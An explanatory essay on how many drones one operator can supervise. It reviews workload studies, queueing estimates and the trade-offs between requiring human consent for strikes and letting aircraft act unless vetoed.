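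In the NASA study, pilots directed their aircraft to surveillance sites, timed each visit with a stopwatch and avoided other traffic. A display warned of approaching aircraft and showed which headings and altitudes were safe. Pilots kept a safe distance in 99 per cent of 265 planned conflicts, and only one of the three failures came from a late response. The number of aircraft under a pilot's control made no significant difference to how fast the pilot reacted to a single conflict. But when two of a pilot's aircraft had conflicts at the same time, the pilot took about 30 seconds to begin manoeuvring the one that was not on the main display, twice as long as for a single conflict.

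Performance declined much more on tasks without an alarm. Pilots overran the assigned time at a site by an average of 16 seconds with one aircraft, 76 seconds with three and 214 seconds with five. They also took longer to send an aircraft back to its route after it had avoided traffic, because no sound signalled that the conflict was over. Monk and colleagues thus found in professional pilots what Cummings and Mitchell had found mainly in students and officers, that an aircraft may wait a long time if nothing draws attention to it.

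Pilots still completed more missions with more aircraft, from 2.9 with one to 9.3 with three and 12.7 with five. They could supervise five aircraft safely in that simulation, but the fourth and fifth added an average of only 1.7 missions each, compared with 3.2 each for the second and third.

The limits differ largely because the operators had different amounts of work for each vehicle. The missile operators chose new targets and left the rest to the software, whereas the NASA pilots set up every visit by hand. The measures also differ, since the missile operators' limit was the point where scores fell and the NASA limit of three was the number pilots found comfortable, so an average of twelve, five and three would not be meaningful.

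### Why a monitoring figure does not apply to targets

The same operator can supervise many aircraft for one task but only a few for another. Suppose the operator has to spend five seconds checking each aircraft's route every two minutes. The basic formula gives 120 / 5 + 1, or 25 aircraft. If each aircraft instead marks a possible target every two minutes, and judging the picture takes a minute, the formula gives 120 / 60 + 1, or three. These figures are also invented, but the contrast is similar to the one between the limits of 15 and three in Porat and colleagues.

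Monitoring is easy to speed up because it is mostly comparing readings with known ranges, which software can do. When Porat and colleagues added warnings to the display, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds, whether they were watching five aircraft or ten. Finding the cause of a fault had taken 13 minutes on average, and the new display did not improve this.

Identifying a target is more like diagnosing a fault than noticing one. The operator has to decide what an ambiguous picture shows, and the time this takes varies widely. A launcher in the open may take a few seconds to identify. For a vehicle at the edge of a wood, the operator may have to send a second aircraft, wait for it to arrive and look again, so one object can take several interactions spread over minutes. A mistaken identification also becomes impossible to correct after the strike, whereas an operator who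 overlooks a small deviation from a route can correct it a minute later.

The robot study suggests that this task can limit the whole team. People who took longer on average to find a city on the map tended to score lower. Crandall and Cummings concluded that helping people with that step would be an effective way to improve the team, and gave automatic target recognition as a real-world example. Such help saves time only to the extent that the operator relies on the software's answer instead of checking it as carefully as before.

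### Swarms and commands to a group

The basic formula does not fit coordinated aircraft, because they are not independent. When B turns for home and the software divides B's sector among A, C and D, one event changes what all four aircraft are doing. Coordination may save the operator from giving three separate instructions, but it may also create work if the operator has to check that none of the new routes crosses a no-go zone or leaves the wood unwatched. Crandall and Cummings assumed that their robots did independent tasks and left teams with dependent tasks to future research.

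The number of possible interactions between aircraft also grows faster than the number of aircraft. Three aircraft form three pairs, and six form 15. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants found three aircraft relatively manageable but had more difficulty with more than six. The study attributes this mainly to interactions between the aircraft, which it describes as increasing exponentially, although the number of pairs grows more slowly than that.

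Supporters of swarms can reply that the operator need not deal with individual aircraft. In the same study, participants could group aircraft into teams and direct each team as a unit, while software handled some of the coordination within it. Neglect time and interaction time then apply to the team. An operator who can handle seven teams of ten aircraft can therefore supervise 70 aircraft. Adding an eleventh aircraft to a team adds no work for the operator as long as the software can handle it.

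The case for one operator supervising many aircraft is convincing for movement, because an instruction to search a valley or keep 500 metres apart takes no longer to give to 20 aircraft than to five. DARPA's OFFSET trials, which used large unarmed groups, support this point. The evidence for armed swarms is thinner. *Automation Architecture* cites research by Lewis and colleagues in which one person could control up to eight search munitions, but only on the assumption that the munitions could find targets and select which munition should attack without human help, a capability that was not yet operational in 2007.

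Even if group commands work perfectly, the operator must still deal individually with any failure that the software cannot resolve, such as a damaged aircraft that could come down on a village. Four of the operator's six kinds of decision also arise one at a time: identifying an object, approving an engagement, aborting and judging the result. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, for example, participants worked with four simulated aircraft that followed their routes and looked for targets on their own. Each possible target still appeared separately, and the participant had to classify it as friendly, neutral or enemy.

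The number of such decisions depends on what the aircraft find, and more aircraft usually find more. If 12 aircraft each mark one object every ten minutes, the operator receives a new picture every 50 seconds on average, however easy the swarm is to steer. An operator who needs a minute for each picture falls another ten seconds behind with every object. The options are to let objects wait, look at each one more briefly, add a second person or let the software decide.

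One approval can sometimes cover several vehicles, as when an operator selects a whole column, but someone still has to notice if an ambulance has joined it.

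## How does the operator's workload change during a mission?

An operator's workload rises and falls during a mission, but most estimates of how many aircraft one person can supervise are based on averages. An operator supervising four aircraft may have almost nothing to do for 20 minutes and then face three problems within one minute. Some ways of measuring workload would not detect such a short peak.

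### Four ways to measure workload

The simplest way to measure workload is to ask the operator. On NASA-TLX (Task Load Index), a widely used questionnaire, people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. They usually fill it in after the task, so one set of ratings covers both the calm and the busy periods. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) that ratings collected after the task are also unsuitable for adjusting the work in real time.

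The workload ratings reflect how people worked, but only loosely. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson's *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* analysed ten pilots who each supervised 12 simulated delivery drones and rerouted them around sudden airspace closures. Its models used the number and timing of the pilots' actions to predict whether a rating would be high or low. The best models were right 64 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the scale, compared with about half the time for guessing. The time a pilot took to send the first new route helped predict ratings on all four scales modelled. Because of pandemic restrictions, the pilots spoke their commands to a researcher who worked the controls, so their ratings covered only part of the work.

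A secondary task measures spare attention. The operator might press a button whenever a light comes on, and slower responses suggest that the main task is taking up more attention. But the extra task adds to the load, and a busy operator may ignore it. A light also tests spare visual attention, so it may show little about an operator who is struggling to follow the radio.

Physiological signals such as heart rate, breathing, pupil size and brain activity provide a continuous record without interrupting the operator, but many of them also change with stress, tiredness and movement.

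Utilization is the share of working time the operator spends on tasks. A planner can estimate it before any aircraft flies, from the number of requests and the time each one takes. However, utilization counts 40 seconds of accepting a route the same as 40 seconds of deciding whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher. If researchers calculate it from mouse clicks and commands, they also count an operator who is watching or thinking as idle.

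### When requests coincide

Suppose each aircraft sends ten requests an hour and the operator needs 40 seconds for each. Six aircraft send 60 requests, which take 2,400 of the hour's 3,600 seconds, a utilization of 67 per cent. Nine aircraft send 90 requests and occupy the whole hour.

If the six aircraft sent exactly one request a minute, the operator would finish each with 20 seconds to spare. If the requests arrive at random, two out of three come in while the operator is already busy. Queueing theory gives the average time before the operator starts on a request:

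average wait = time per request × utilization / (2 × (1 − utilization))

| Aircraft | Utilization | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 67% | 40 seconds |
| 7 | 78% | 70 seconds |
| 8 | 89% | 160 seconds |
| 9 | 100% | Grows without limit |

The formula assumes that every request takes exactly 40 seconds. If some requests, such as identifying a target, take much longer, waits can easily double. Random arrivals also make some periods far busier than average. With six aircraft, about 13 per cent of five-minute periods bring eight or more requests, which is more than five minutes of work.

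Requests from different aircraft often have a common cause, which makes the problem worse. A storm or a newly discovered air-defence site can affect every aircraft at once. If all six ask for help at the same moment, the sixth waits 200 seconds, even if the operator receives no other requests that hour and utilization is only 7 per cent.

### The 70 per cent limit

Planners often treat 70 per cent utilization as the most an operator can sustain. The missile study and the other studies Cummings and Mitchell cite support this limit, but people in the robot study did well with four robots at much higher utilization.

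The waits in the table may explain why the limit varies. They lengthen at an increasing rate as utilization rises, with no abrupt change at 70 per cent, where the average wait is about 47 seconds. Whether that is too long depends on what the aircraft is doing. One circling over an empty field can wait several minutes, but one flying towards an air-defence site may need attention in less than 47 seconds.

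Measured utilization also includes work operators create for themselves. Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, gave people different small amounts of required work and found that they drifted towards a similar level of activity, well above what the task demanded. An operator who is busy 70 per cent of the time may therefore have much more slack than one whose required tasks alone take 70 per cent, because the first could drop optional work when a problem arises. The 70 per cent limit is a reasonable planning margin, but the evidence does not show that performance collapses at that point.

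### OFFSET: one operator and about 100 robots

In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) recorded the workload of operators who directed far larger groups. They collected the data in November 2021 at the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET (Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, held at an Army urban training site at Fort Campbell.

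The swarm consisted of small commercial multirotor drones and ground robots costing about $750 to $3,900 each. On the main days of data collection, the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles ready and added 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the operator commanded in the same way. On 16 November, for example, one operator had 91 real vehicles, later joined by 30 simulated ones, and deployed 103 different vehicles. At least 12 of those deployed must have been simulated, and the 103 were not necessarily all moving at once.

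The operator wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the site. The team wrote a mission plan in advance, and the operator started its phases: gathering information, finding an important target and securing it. The operator also issued commands called tactics, such as an order to survey a building. The software could choose nearby vehicles with suitable equipment, and the vehicles planned their own routes. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and passed on messages by radio.

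Printed tags around the site stood for hostile fighters, explosives, civilians and clues. The robots recognised the tags automatically, so the operator did not have to identify anything from video. Adams and colleagues expect that live video or less reliable recognition would increase the workload.

#### How the algorithm estimated workload

The algorithm divided workload into cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical components. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded noise. Neural networks estimated the components from 30-second stretches of these data. The algorithm then combined the estimates with equal weight into an overall score, which it updated every five seconds. A score of 25 or less counted as underload and 60 or more as overload. The threshold of 60 is not comparable with the 70 per cent limit on utilization,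 which is a percentage of busy time.

About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the operators to rate their workload, stress and fatigue. These ratings missed some of the hardest moments. On 17 November, for example, a distraction prevented the only rating due at a moment of high estimated workload.

#### How often and why operators were overloaded

About 3 per cent of the usable workload estimates from 12 shifts (377 of 12,181) indicated overload, and none indicated underload. IEEE Spectrum reported this as overload for only 3 per cent of the time, but the share varied greatly between shifts.

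| Shift | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November, 15:00 | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| 14 November, 08:00 | About 90 real, plus simulated ones | 0.5% |
| 16 November, 10:00 | 91 real, later also 30 simulated | 7.7% |
| 17 November, 12:00 | Up to 118 real or 125 simulated, changing during the shift | 6.1% |
| 18 November, 10:00 | 27 real | 2.3% |
| 18 November, 13:30 | 140 real and 50 simulated, shared by two operators | 0% (one operator measured) |

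The number of vehicles did not reliably predict overload in these shifts. The shift with the highest share of overload involved 26 simulated vehicles, which the operator directed from a hotel conference room on a rainy day. The shift with the most vehicles had no overload, but two people shared the work and the radio network failed for part of the time.

The shift of 16 November shows how an average can mislead. Important visitors were watching for the first 35 minutes, and the team wanted to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. Vehicles that start together often block one another. The operator would normally have let the software resolve this, but this time stepped in early with new commands. During the visit, 16 per cent of the workload estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5 per cent afterwards. The highest score, 70, came while the operator was working out which vehicles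 were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been knocked out by a simulated enemy.

The longest overload in the exercise, on 17 November, lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, as the operator tried to issue commands while the radio network kept failing. One operator recalled "flying blind" on another occasion, when position data arrived at least half a minute late.

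Both operators said that choosing vehicles individually added to their workload. In one shift, an operator had to pick out simulated drones from among real ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. Much of the overload therefore came when the automation malfunctioned or the operators could not rely on it.

#### What two operators could not show

The exercise had only two operators, both of whom had helped to develop the system. They had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week, so their results are weak evidence of how a newly trained soldier would cope. One of them accounted for 263 of the 377 overload estimates, but the two worked under different conditions, so the effect of the operator cannot be separated from the effect of the conditions. The exercise also did not compare swarm sizes on the same mission.

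Vision is the largest gap in the measurements. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average value for visual workload from a model of one person supervising a single aircraft. The algorithm therefore could not detect when the operator had too much to look at. Yet one of the operators considered vision the largest part of the workload, at 35 per cent.

Other errors raised the scores. At the start of the visitors' shift, the estimate for physical workload was 61, but the operator, who reported high stress, rated it at 18. Adams and colleagues attribute such estimates to the effect of stress on heart rate and breathing. The count of 377 could therefore be too high or too low.

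The exercise is good evidence that one expert can direct about 100 mostly self-sufficient robots on this kind of mission, but it provides no evidence that the same person could judge 100 video images or approve strikes.

### When the number of aircraft changes

Aircraft may join or leave an operator's group during a mission, and the workload before the change might affect how the new workload feels. Hunt and colleagues tested this in two online studies with members of the public, 16 in the first and 18 in the second. Participants watched seven-second clips of a simulated swarm of drones in four colours. One drone vanished during each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7.

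In the first study, the swarm had between 4 and 20 drones, and its size changed by no more than two drones from one clip to the next. In the second, it had between 8 and 24 drones, and its size changed by up to 16. The researchers compared each result with clips that showed the same number of drones but followed no change in swarm size.

After a small increase in swarm size, participants generally rated their workload the same as or lower than they did when the swarm had already been that size. After a small decrease, they generally rated it the same or higher. Hunt and colleagues call this lingering load "workload residue". Small changes had little effect on accuracy. When the swarm changed by eight drones, the pattern in the ratings disappeared, but accuracy fell after increases and improved after decreases. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a large change makes people reset mentally.

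The small changes may have a simpler explanation than lingering workload. People who give one rating after another may stay close to their last answer, which would produce the same pattern. Hunt and colleagues report no significance tests, and the groups were small. Participants also only watched, and the researchers note that software could often flag a missing drone. The result justifies testing how operators cope when they receive extra aircraft, but it is too weak to support a rule for how many to add at a time.

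### Too little to do

Low workload is a separate hazard because people's attention tends to decline over time when little happens, an effect psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Many laboratory vigilance tests require a person to watch for one kind of rare signal. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, notes that operators of several aircraft instead switch between tasks with help from automation, so findings from the simpler tests may not apply to them.

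In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013) tested people for four hours in a simulation of several uninhabited vehicles. MIT News reported that participants monitored four aircraft and created search tasks for them. The system needed their input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. If each input took 40 seconds, the inputs would have occupied 2 to 7 per cent of their time.

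On average, participants were distracted for almost half of the four-hour session, and their ability to keep their attention on the task declined over time. But they generally reacted faster to system-generated events as the session went on, perhaps because of practice. A quick response to a prompt is therefore poor evidence that the operator has been paying attention between prompts.

Distraction did not always lead to poor results. The best performer was attentive for most of the session. The second-best was distracted for almost a third of the time but scored only 1 per cent lower, because he kept switching his attention back to the vehicles. Four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the session. Mastracchio and colleagues conclude that people can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently, but they did not establish how often or for how long an operator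 should switch.

In a thesis on what appears to be the same experiment, Hart found that operators who spent more time focused on the task performed better, especially at tracking targets. Busier operators did better at searching for and destroying targets, but their activity made it harder for the automation to track targets. Giving a bored operator more to do can therefore interfere with software that was working well.

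Four hours is also shorter than the 8 to 12 hours Hart gives for real missions with low workload. An operator whose attention has drifted for that long is exposed to the out-of-the-loop problem.

### Staffing by average workload

Suppose that an operator supervises six aircraft on an eight-hour mission. Each aircraft sends four requests an hour for seven quiet hours and 25 requests in one busy hour, and each request takes 40 seconds to handle. The operator is busy 27 per cent of the time in a quiet hour, but the busy hour brings 100 minutes of work. The average over the mission is 44 per cent, and a planner who looked only at the average might conclude that the operator could take on more aircraft.

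In the busy hour, the operator can deal with 90 of the 150 requests, which leaves 60 waiting. Clearing them takes almost another hour, because new requests keep arriving. Adding three aircraft to make use of the quiet hours would raise the average workload to 66 per cent, still below the 70 per cent limit. But the busy hour would then bring 150 minutes of work and end with a backlog of 135 requests instead of 60.

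The extra aircraft would not necessarily keep the operator alert in the quiet hours either, because attention could still lapse between routine requests. A planner needs to know how long the busiest period lasts, how long each aircraft can safely wait and who can take over some of the work. Chandarana and colleagues propose predicting workload in real time to suggest when an operator should hand some vehicles to a colleague. Software could also take over more of the tasks then. With the original six aircraft, two people sharing the busy hour's work equally would each still be busy 83 per cent of the time.

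## Should the aircraft wait for consent or act unless stopped?

When requests arrive faster than the operator can answer them, aircraft managed by consent wait, while those managed by exception go ahead unchecked once the countdown ends.

### One request under both arrangements

Suppose aircraft C's software proposes leaving the search pattern to circle the wood at low altitude and look more closely at the possible launcher. The operator has just heard over the radio that there is an anti-aircraft gun north of the wood. The software does not have this information, so the operator should refuse.

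| The operator | Consent | Exception, with a 30-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Is free and remembers the gun | Refuses, and C stays where it is | Vetoes the plan, and C stays where it is |
| Is busy with B for a minute | C waits a minute, then gets a refusal | C sets off after 30 seconds and may come within range of the gun |
| Has forgotten the gun | Approves, and C flies into range | Lets the countdown run, and C flies into range |
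| Has left the control station | C goes on searching | C flies into range |

The two arrangements give different results only when the operator doesn't answer in time, so the designer is in effect choosing whether silence counts as refusal or consent. An operator who has forgotten the gun sends C into danger under either arrangement.

If the report of the gun had been false, waiting for consent would have been the worse choice. A busy operator would have delayed the closer look by a minute, and the launcher might have driven off. An aircraft that acted unless stopped would have avoided that delay at no added risk from the gun.

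If the aircraft must wait for consent, the operator has to approve a plan before it is carried out. This might prompt a closer look, or approval might become a habit. If the aircraft acts unless stopped, the operator saves effort but can more easily overlook a bad plan. A single request cannot show whether one arrangement makes the operator more likely to be mistaken.

### Consent and exception with up to four aircraft

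Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared the two approaches in a 2002 simulation that later researchers studying multiple aircraft often cite. McCarley and Wickens summarise its design and results in *Human Factors Implications of UAVs in the National Airspace*. Participants supervised one, two or four aircraft on pre-programmed routes. They had to find four targets at unknown locations, three enemy and one friendly, while avoiding enemy fire. Some participants managed events without help. Others had a decision aid that worked either by consent or by exception, and was right either every time or 95 per cent of the time.

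Consent gave the best mission efficiency, measured as enemy targets destroyed divided by missiles fired. Exception did no better than manual control. Participants were more likely to catch the aid's false alarms under consent. They also rated their own situation awareness highest under consent, and gave especially low ratings under exception with the 95 per cent aid, which made occasional mistakes.

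Under both manual control and consent, however, participants' NASA-TLX workload ratings rose with the number of aircraft. On a second scale, which asks people to compare conditions, they rated consent as more work than exception when the aid was imperfect. The test stopped at four aircraft, so it does not show whether consent keeps its advantage with eight or twelve. The efficiency measure also favours caution, because an operator who fires one missile and hits one target scores higher than one who fires four and hits three.

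Later results are less clear. In 2004, Ruff and other colleagues compared consent and exception again, with two and four aircraft, and found no consistent difference. *Automation Architecture* cites both studies as showing that consent is superior, which overstates the 2004 result. *Situation Awareness in Multiple UAV Control* compared three management styles with one and two aircraft. Participants made more errors with two aircraft, but the management style made no significant difference. This would be expected if operators with only two aircraft can usually answer in time.

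### The MIT experiment: more help, worse results

The experiment that Cummings and Mitchell used for their capacity predictions also compared people's performance at different levels of automation. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) gives the fullest account. The four versions of the software were a table of text (roughly level 1 on the 1978 scale), a timeline (level 2), a timeline with warnings and suggestions (level 4), and a timeline that handled arming and firing unless the operator stopped it (level 6). Participants earned points for destroying the right targets and checking the damage. They lost points for striking wrong targets, flying into threat areas and bringing aircraft home late.

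The four versions produced similar scores in the quieter session. Scores fell in the busier one, and people with the warnings and suggestions did worst. The exception version had the highest average, but its lead over the table and the plain timeline was not statistically significant.

The warnings were meant to spread out the work. The software searched the next 15 minutes for moments when several aircraft would need attention at once, highlighted them and suggested postponing a strike. The participant then had to ask a simulated headquarters for the delay. Headquarters almost always agreed to requests made at least 15 minutes ahead and never to those made at the last moment.

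Participants with this version asked for more delays than anyone else, and often kept asking until it was too late. Each delay could also create a new conflict later. Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add that people under pressure treated all predicted conflicts as equally likely, although conflicts 10 to 15 minutes away were much less certain than those in the next five. People with the plain table could not easily see distant conflicts, so they dealt with deadlines as they came up and did better.

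The version with suggestions, which Mitchell and colleagues treat as the closest to management by consent, gave advice about the schedule. Participants using it gave the commands to arm and fire themselves, as did those with the table and the plain timeline. Its low scores, which seem to contradict Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, are therefore evidence that advice can distract a busy operator, but little evidence about whether a strike should need approval.

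#### Strikes on cancelled targets

Under management by exception, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed the action. Up to 30 seconds before each arming or firing, a coloured box showed the target, the action and a countdown. The software fired only if the aircraft was at its assigned target, armed and within the permitted time. The participant was responsible for checking that the strike was still appropriate.

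Headquarters sometimes cancelled a target by sending a red message with a sound. Participants still destroyed seven cancelled targets in the busier sessions and one in the quieter ones. Each participant nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the busier session and two in the quieter one. If all of those chances arose, the error rates were about 19 and 4 per cent.

According to the summary of the 2005 report, exception led to more of these wrong strikes, but the statistical test does not support a difference between versions. The p-value was 0.878, which means that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 88 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell suggest that people using exception trusted the software to fire and did not check the orders, a case of automation bias. They may be right, but people with the table, who fired by hand, also made more of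 these errors than the two middle groups. There were only eight errors among four groups of three people, which is too few to tell.

The experiment gives better evidence that workload matters. Participants made significantly more wrong strikes in the busier sessions, when they had less time to connect a message in one window with an aircraft in another.

#### Awareness and spare attention

People using management by exception scored highest for understanding the current situation, perhaps because giving fewer commands left them more time to look. They were no better at anticipating what would happen next, which a person needs to do to know when to veto an action. The two accounts give different sources for these scores. The 2005 report attributes them to an observer's ratings, after the participants' answers to questions were rejected as an unreliable measure. The later paper gives the same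 statistical results but attributes them to those answers.

Exception also freed less attention than one might expect, since people using it took about as long to answer messages as people with the table. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people using exception had to work harder to track actions they were not carrying out themselves.

Of two overloaded participants, one concentrated on two of the four aircraft at a time, missed three targets and let one aircraft stray slightly into a dangerous area. The other tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left one aircraft circling for nearly five minutes before noticing. These are only two cases, but ignoring some aircraft for a while may be sensible if those aircraft do something safe in the meantime. If aircraft can use weapons unless the operator stops them, an ignored aircraft could attack.

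### When a veto is real

A veto is useful only if it can reach the aircraft before the action becomes irreversible. The operator may still be dealing with something else when the notice arrives. They then have to notice it, understand it and decide, and both the notice and the veto take time to travel. The condition is:

time until the action is irreversible > queuing + noticing + understanding + deciding + transmission

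The left side may be shorter or longer than the countdown. If C begins a turn when the countdown ends, the operator can still turn it back, but nobody can recall an unguided bomb once it leaves the aircraft.

Suppose A, C and D each announce an action at the same moment. Each notice stays open for 30 seconds, and the operator needs 12 seconds to understand it and decide. Even if the operator starts immediately, they finish the third decision at 36 seconds, six seconds after the notice has closed. The last column adds five seconds for the operator to notice the first message and two seconds for transmission, one in each direction.

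| Notice | Judgement finished, with no other delay | Veto reaches the aircraft, with the added delays |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 seconds | 19 seconds |
| C | 24 seconds | 31 seconds |
| D | 36 seconds | 43 seconds |

An ordinary delay of seven seconds thus cuts the number of usable vetoes from two to one. All three would be usable only if the windows stayed open for more than 43 seconds. Under consent, the operator would not finish the third judgement any sooner, but D would not act in the meantime.

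The 12-second figure is also an average at best. The operator may need three seconds if D's picture shows a launcher in the open, but 40 seconds may not be enough if it shows something half hidden by trees. The window would then close before the operator had finished, even if D's notice were the only one. The operator is therefore least likely to finish in time in doubtful cases, where a veto matters most.

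Random arrivals cause the same problem without any simultaneous notices. In the earlier example of six aircraft, the operator received 60 requests an hour and needed 40 seconds for each. If those requests were notices with a 60-second window, the operator would have to start on each within 20 seconds. Queueing theory gives the chance of that as about 47 per cent, so more than half would expire before the operator had finished with them. (This assumes that the operator takes the notices in order and gives each one its full 40 seconds. Skipping expired notices would improve the odds for the rest.)

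The second study by Ruff and colleagues used shorter override windows. In its first experiment, participants had 40 seconds to override the software's handling of an image and 15 seconds to override a new route. Many carried out the recommendation themselves before the countdown ended, more often with two aircraft than with four. This may explain why consent and exception gave similar results, since people were approving many of the actions under both.

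A second experiment, with four aircraft, compared these limits with shorter ones of 15 seconds for images and 10 for routes. McCarley and Wickens report that under exception, the shorter limits raised workload ratings and worsened performance on both tasks. Participants also worked faster, presumably because they felt hurried, but the software still acted by itself more often. The route task was harder than in the first experiment, so the two experiments' scores are not directly comparable. The comparison between short and long limits is still good evidence that a countdown increases the operator's workload, which it is meant to reduce.

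An operator who lacks time to review each pending action could put them all on hold and review them afterwards. If one button does this, pressing it takes a second or two. The aircraft then wait for an answer, so the operator has switched them from management by exception to management by consent.

### What a lost link does to each arrangement

Both arrangements rely on messages between the operator and the aircraft, which jamming, terrain or a fault can interrupt. Under consent, the aircraft does not act if its request or the operator's approval fails to get through, just as it does not act if the operator is absent.

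Under exception, C sends its notice, starts the countdown and receives no reply. The operator may have agreed, missed the notice or sent a veto that never arrived, and C cannot distinguish these cases. If C then acts, the human was out of the loop for that action, even if the system is described as human-on-the-loop.

A designer can avoid this by starting the countdown only after the control station confirms that the notice is on the screen, and by cancelling the action if the link drops before the countdown ends. The confirmation shows only that the notice was displayed, so it does not help if the operator is looking elsewhere.

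A different weakness of consent is that an approval can arrive late. Suppose the operator approves a strike, but the link fails for two minutes and the approval reaches C only when contact returns. By then the launcher may have driven off, or a family may have stopped beside it. An approval therefore needs an expiry time, after which C must request approval again.

During a longer interruption, each aircraft needs instructions it can follow alone. The main options differ greatly in how far human decisions still apply.

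| What the aircraft does | What a person has already decided | What nobody can do until the link returns |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | The route home and when to take it | Redirect it, for example around a storm |
| Loiters | Where to circle and for how long | Use it for anything else or extend the time |
| Continues an approved task | The task and, for an attack, the particular target | Correct the task or abort the attack |
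| Selects a new target | Only general instructions, such as an area and a type of vehicle | Judge the target or stop the attack |

When an aircraft returns or loiters, it carries out a decision that a person made in advance for that situation, and no new decision to use force is involved. Both actions are still dangerous, because the aircraft can collide with another or run out of fuel. Loitering also needs a second instruction for what to do when the loiter time ends.

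Continuing an approved task is harder to judge, because some decisions go out of date faster than others. An instruction for A to photograph a valley will probably still make sense in half an hour, but a change in the next minute could make an approved strike on the launcher wrong. The approval also covers only that launcher. If C loses sight of it and C's software picks out a similar truck nearby, C has in effect selected a new target.

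If an aircraft selects a new target during the interruption, no person has decided anything about that target. Under the American definitions, the aircraft is then an unsupervised autonomous weapon system, even if its stop control worked at takeoff. Law or policy may forbid this, but neither management by consent nor management by exception can prevent it unless the software also enforces the limit when the link is down.

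### The case for acting unless stopped

Management by exception, in which the aircraft act unless stopped, is faster than waiting for consent. If a missile is about to hit, a crew that has to approve each defensive shot may do so too late. Speed matters less for the four aircraft over the wood, because a parked launcher may stay where it is for minutes. How much it matters depends on how long consent takes compared with how long the opportunity lasts.

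A second argument is that consent overloads operators, because every proposal adds a task and the aircraft stop making progress when tasks pile up. Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, note that people must work closely with planning software because it can fail in circumstances its designers did not expect, but that this collaboration could cause high workload. In the MIT experiment, the aircraft spent the least time waiting for attention under exception.

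This argument is strong for routine actions, but it mostly fails for weapons, because an overloaded operator can't use the veto either. Management by exception saves the most time when the operator is too busy to check anything, but then it no longer provides human control.

The third argument concerns jamming. If aircraft need approval for each attack, an enemy who cuts the link can stop the attacks without shooting down any aircraft. DARPA's CODE programme addressed part of this problem by letting aircraft coordinate while communications were poor. But if the link fails completely, the operator cannot veto an attack either. The argument therefore supports either letting the aircraft attack unsupervised or limiting them to targets that a person has already approved, but it does not particularly support a veto.

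### The case for waiting

The main argument for requiring consent is that nobody can undo a strike on the wrong vehicle. It is reasonable to accept many delays to avoid an error this serious.

Uncertain identification is another reason to wait for consent. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* contrasts military command, where acting unless stopped can be dangerous because the situation is so uncertain, with shutting down a nuclear reactor that is close to danger, where it can work well. Software errors also have different consequences in the two cases, since an unnecessary shutdown wastes money and electricity, while an unnecessary strike may kill people.

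The accuracy that makes software useful on average may also be far too low for weapons. McCarley and Wickens cite research in which automation that was right more than about 80 per cent of the time could support performance, although they warn that this threshold is far from absolute. An operator might welcome route suggestions that are wrong one time in five, but attacking the wrong target that often would be unacceptable.

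Those who favor letting the aircraft act unless stopped can answer that operators may come to approve plans out of habit. In a system by Dunlap and colleagues, uninhabited combat aircraft proposed plans, which the operator could accept, reject or replace. According to *Automation Architecture*, operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and strikes on non-targets increased at the higher levels of automation. Requiring consent therefore ensures that a person has approved the plan, but not that they have checked the target. It still prevents the aircraft from going ahead when the operator is too busy to respond or absent, which the alternative does not.

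### Exception for navigation, consent for weapons

One compromise is to let the aircraft change their routes unless stopped but require approval before they use a weapon. Nemyx divides the work similarly, with the operator selecting targets and the attack automated. In the example, B would turn for home when its fuel ran low even if the operator was busy, and C would hold its fire until the operator had looked at the vehicle. In both cases the default is the safer outcome, and the operator has more time to decide whether to use a weapon.

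The experiments do not test this compromise directly. The exception version in the MIT study was almost the reverse, because the software fired the weapons unless stopped while the participants replanned the routes themselves. Ruff and colleagues applied the same arrangement to both images and routes in 2004. The experiment by Calhoun and colleagues is evidence against mixing levels of automation in this way, so the benefit of the compromise would have to outweigh any confusion it causes.

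Navigation and weapons decisions are also harder to separate than the compromise requires. C's flight towards the gun was a navigation decision, and it could have led to the loss of the aircraft. When B turns for home, the operator loses the only view of the far side of the wood. If the operator misses the notice that B is leaving and then approves C's strike, they may not realise that nobody is watching the far side, where people could be approaching. They would then have approved the strike on weaker evidence because of a route change they hadn't checked.

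A better rule is to require consent when the operator could not reverse the action before it does serious harm. B could then return unless stopped, if the rest of the plan can wait a few minutes. A route into a defended area should need consent, although it is only navigation. If the aircraft can safely disarm a weapon again, it could arm the weapon unless stopped, which would save time, and still wait for approval to fire. But arming removes one barrier to an accidental release, so this depends on how reliable the weapon is.

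An aircraft should need consent to start an attack but not to stop one. If C's software detects a person beside the launcher after the operator has approved the strike, C can hold fire immediately and request approval again. If the person turns out to be a shadow, the delay may let the launcher escape, but the operator can still approve the strike as long as C has the launcher in view.

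## What does human confirmation before a strike check?

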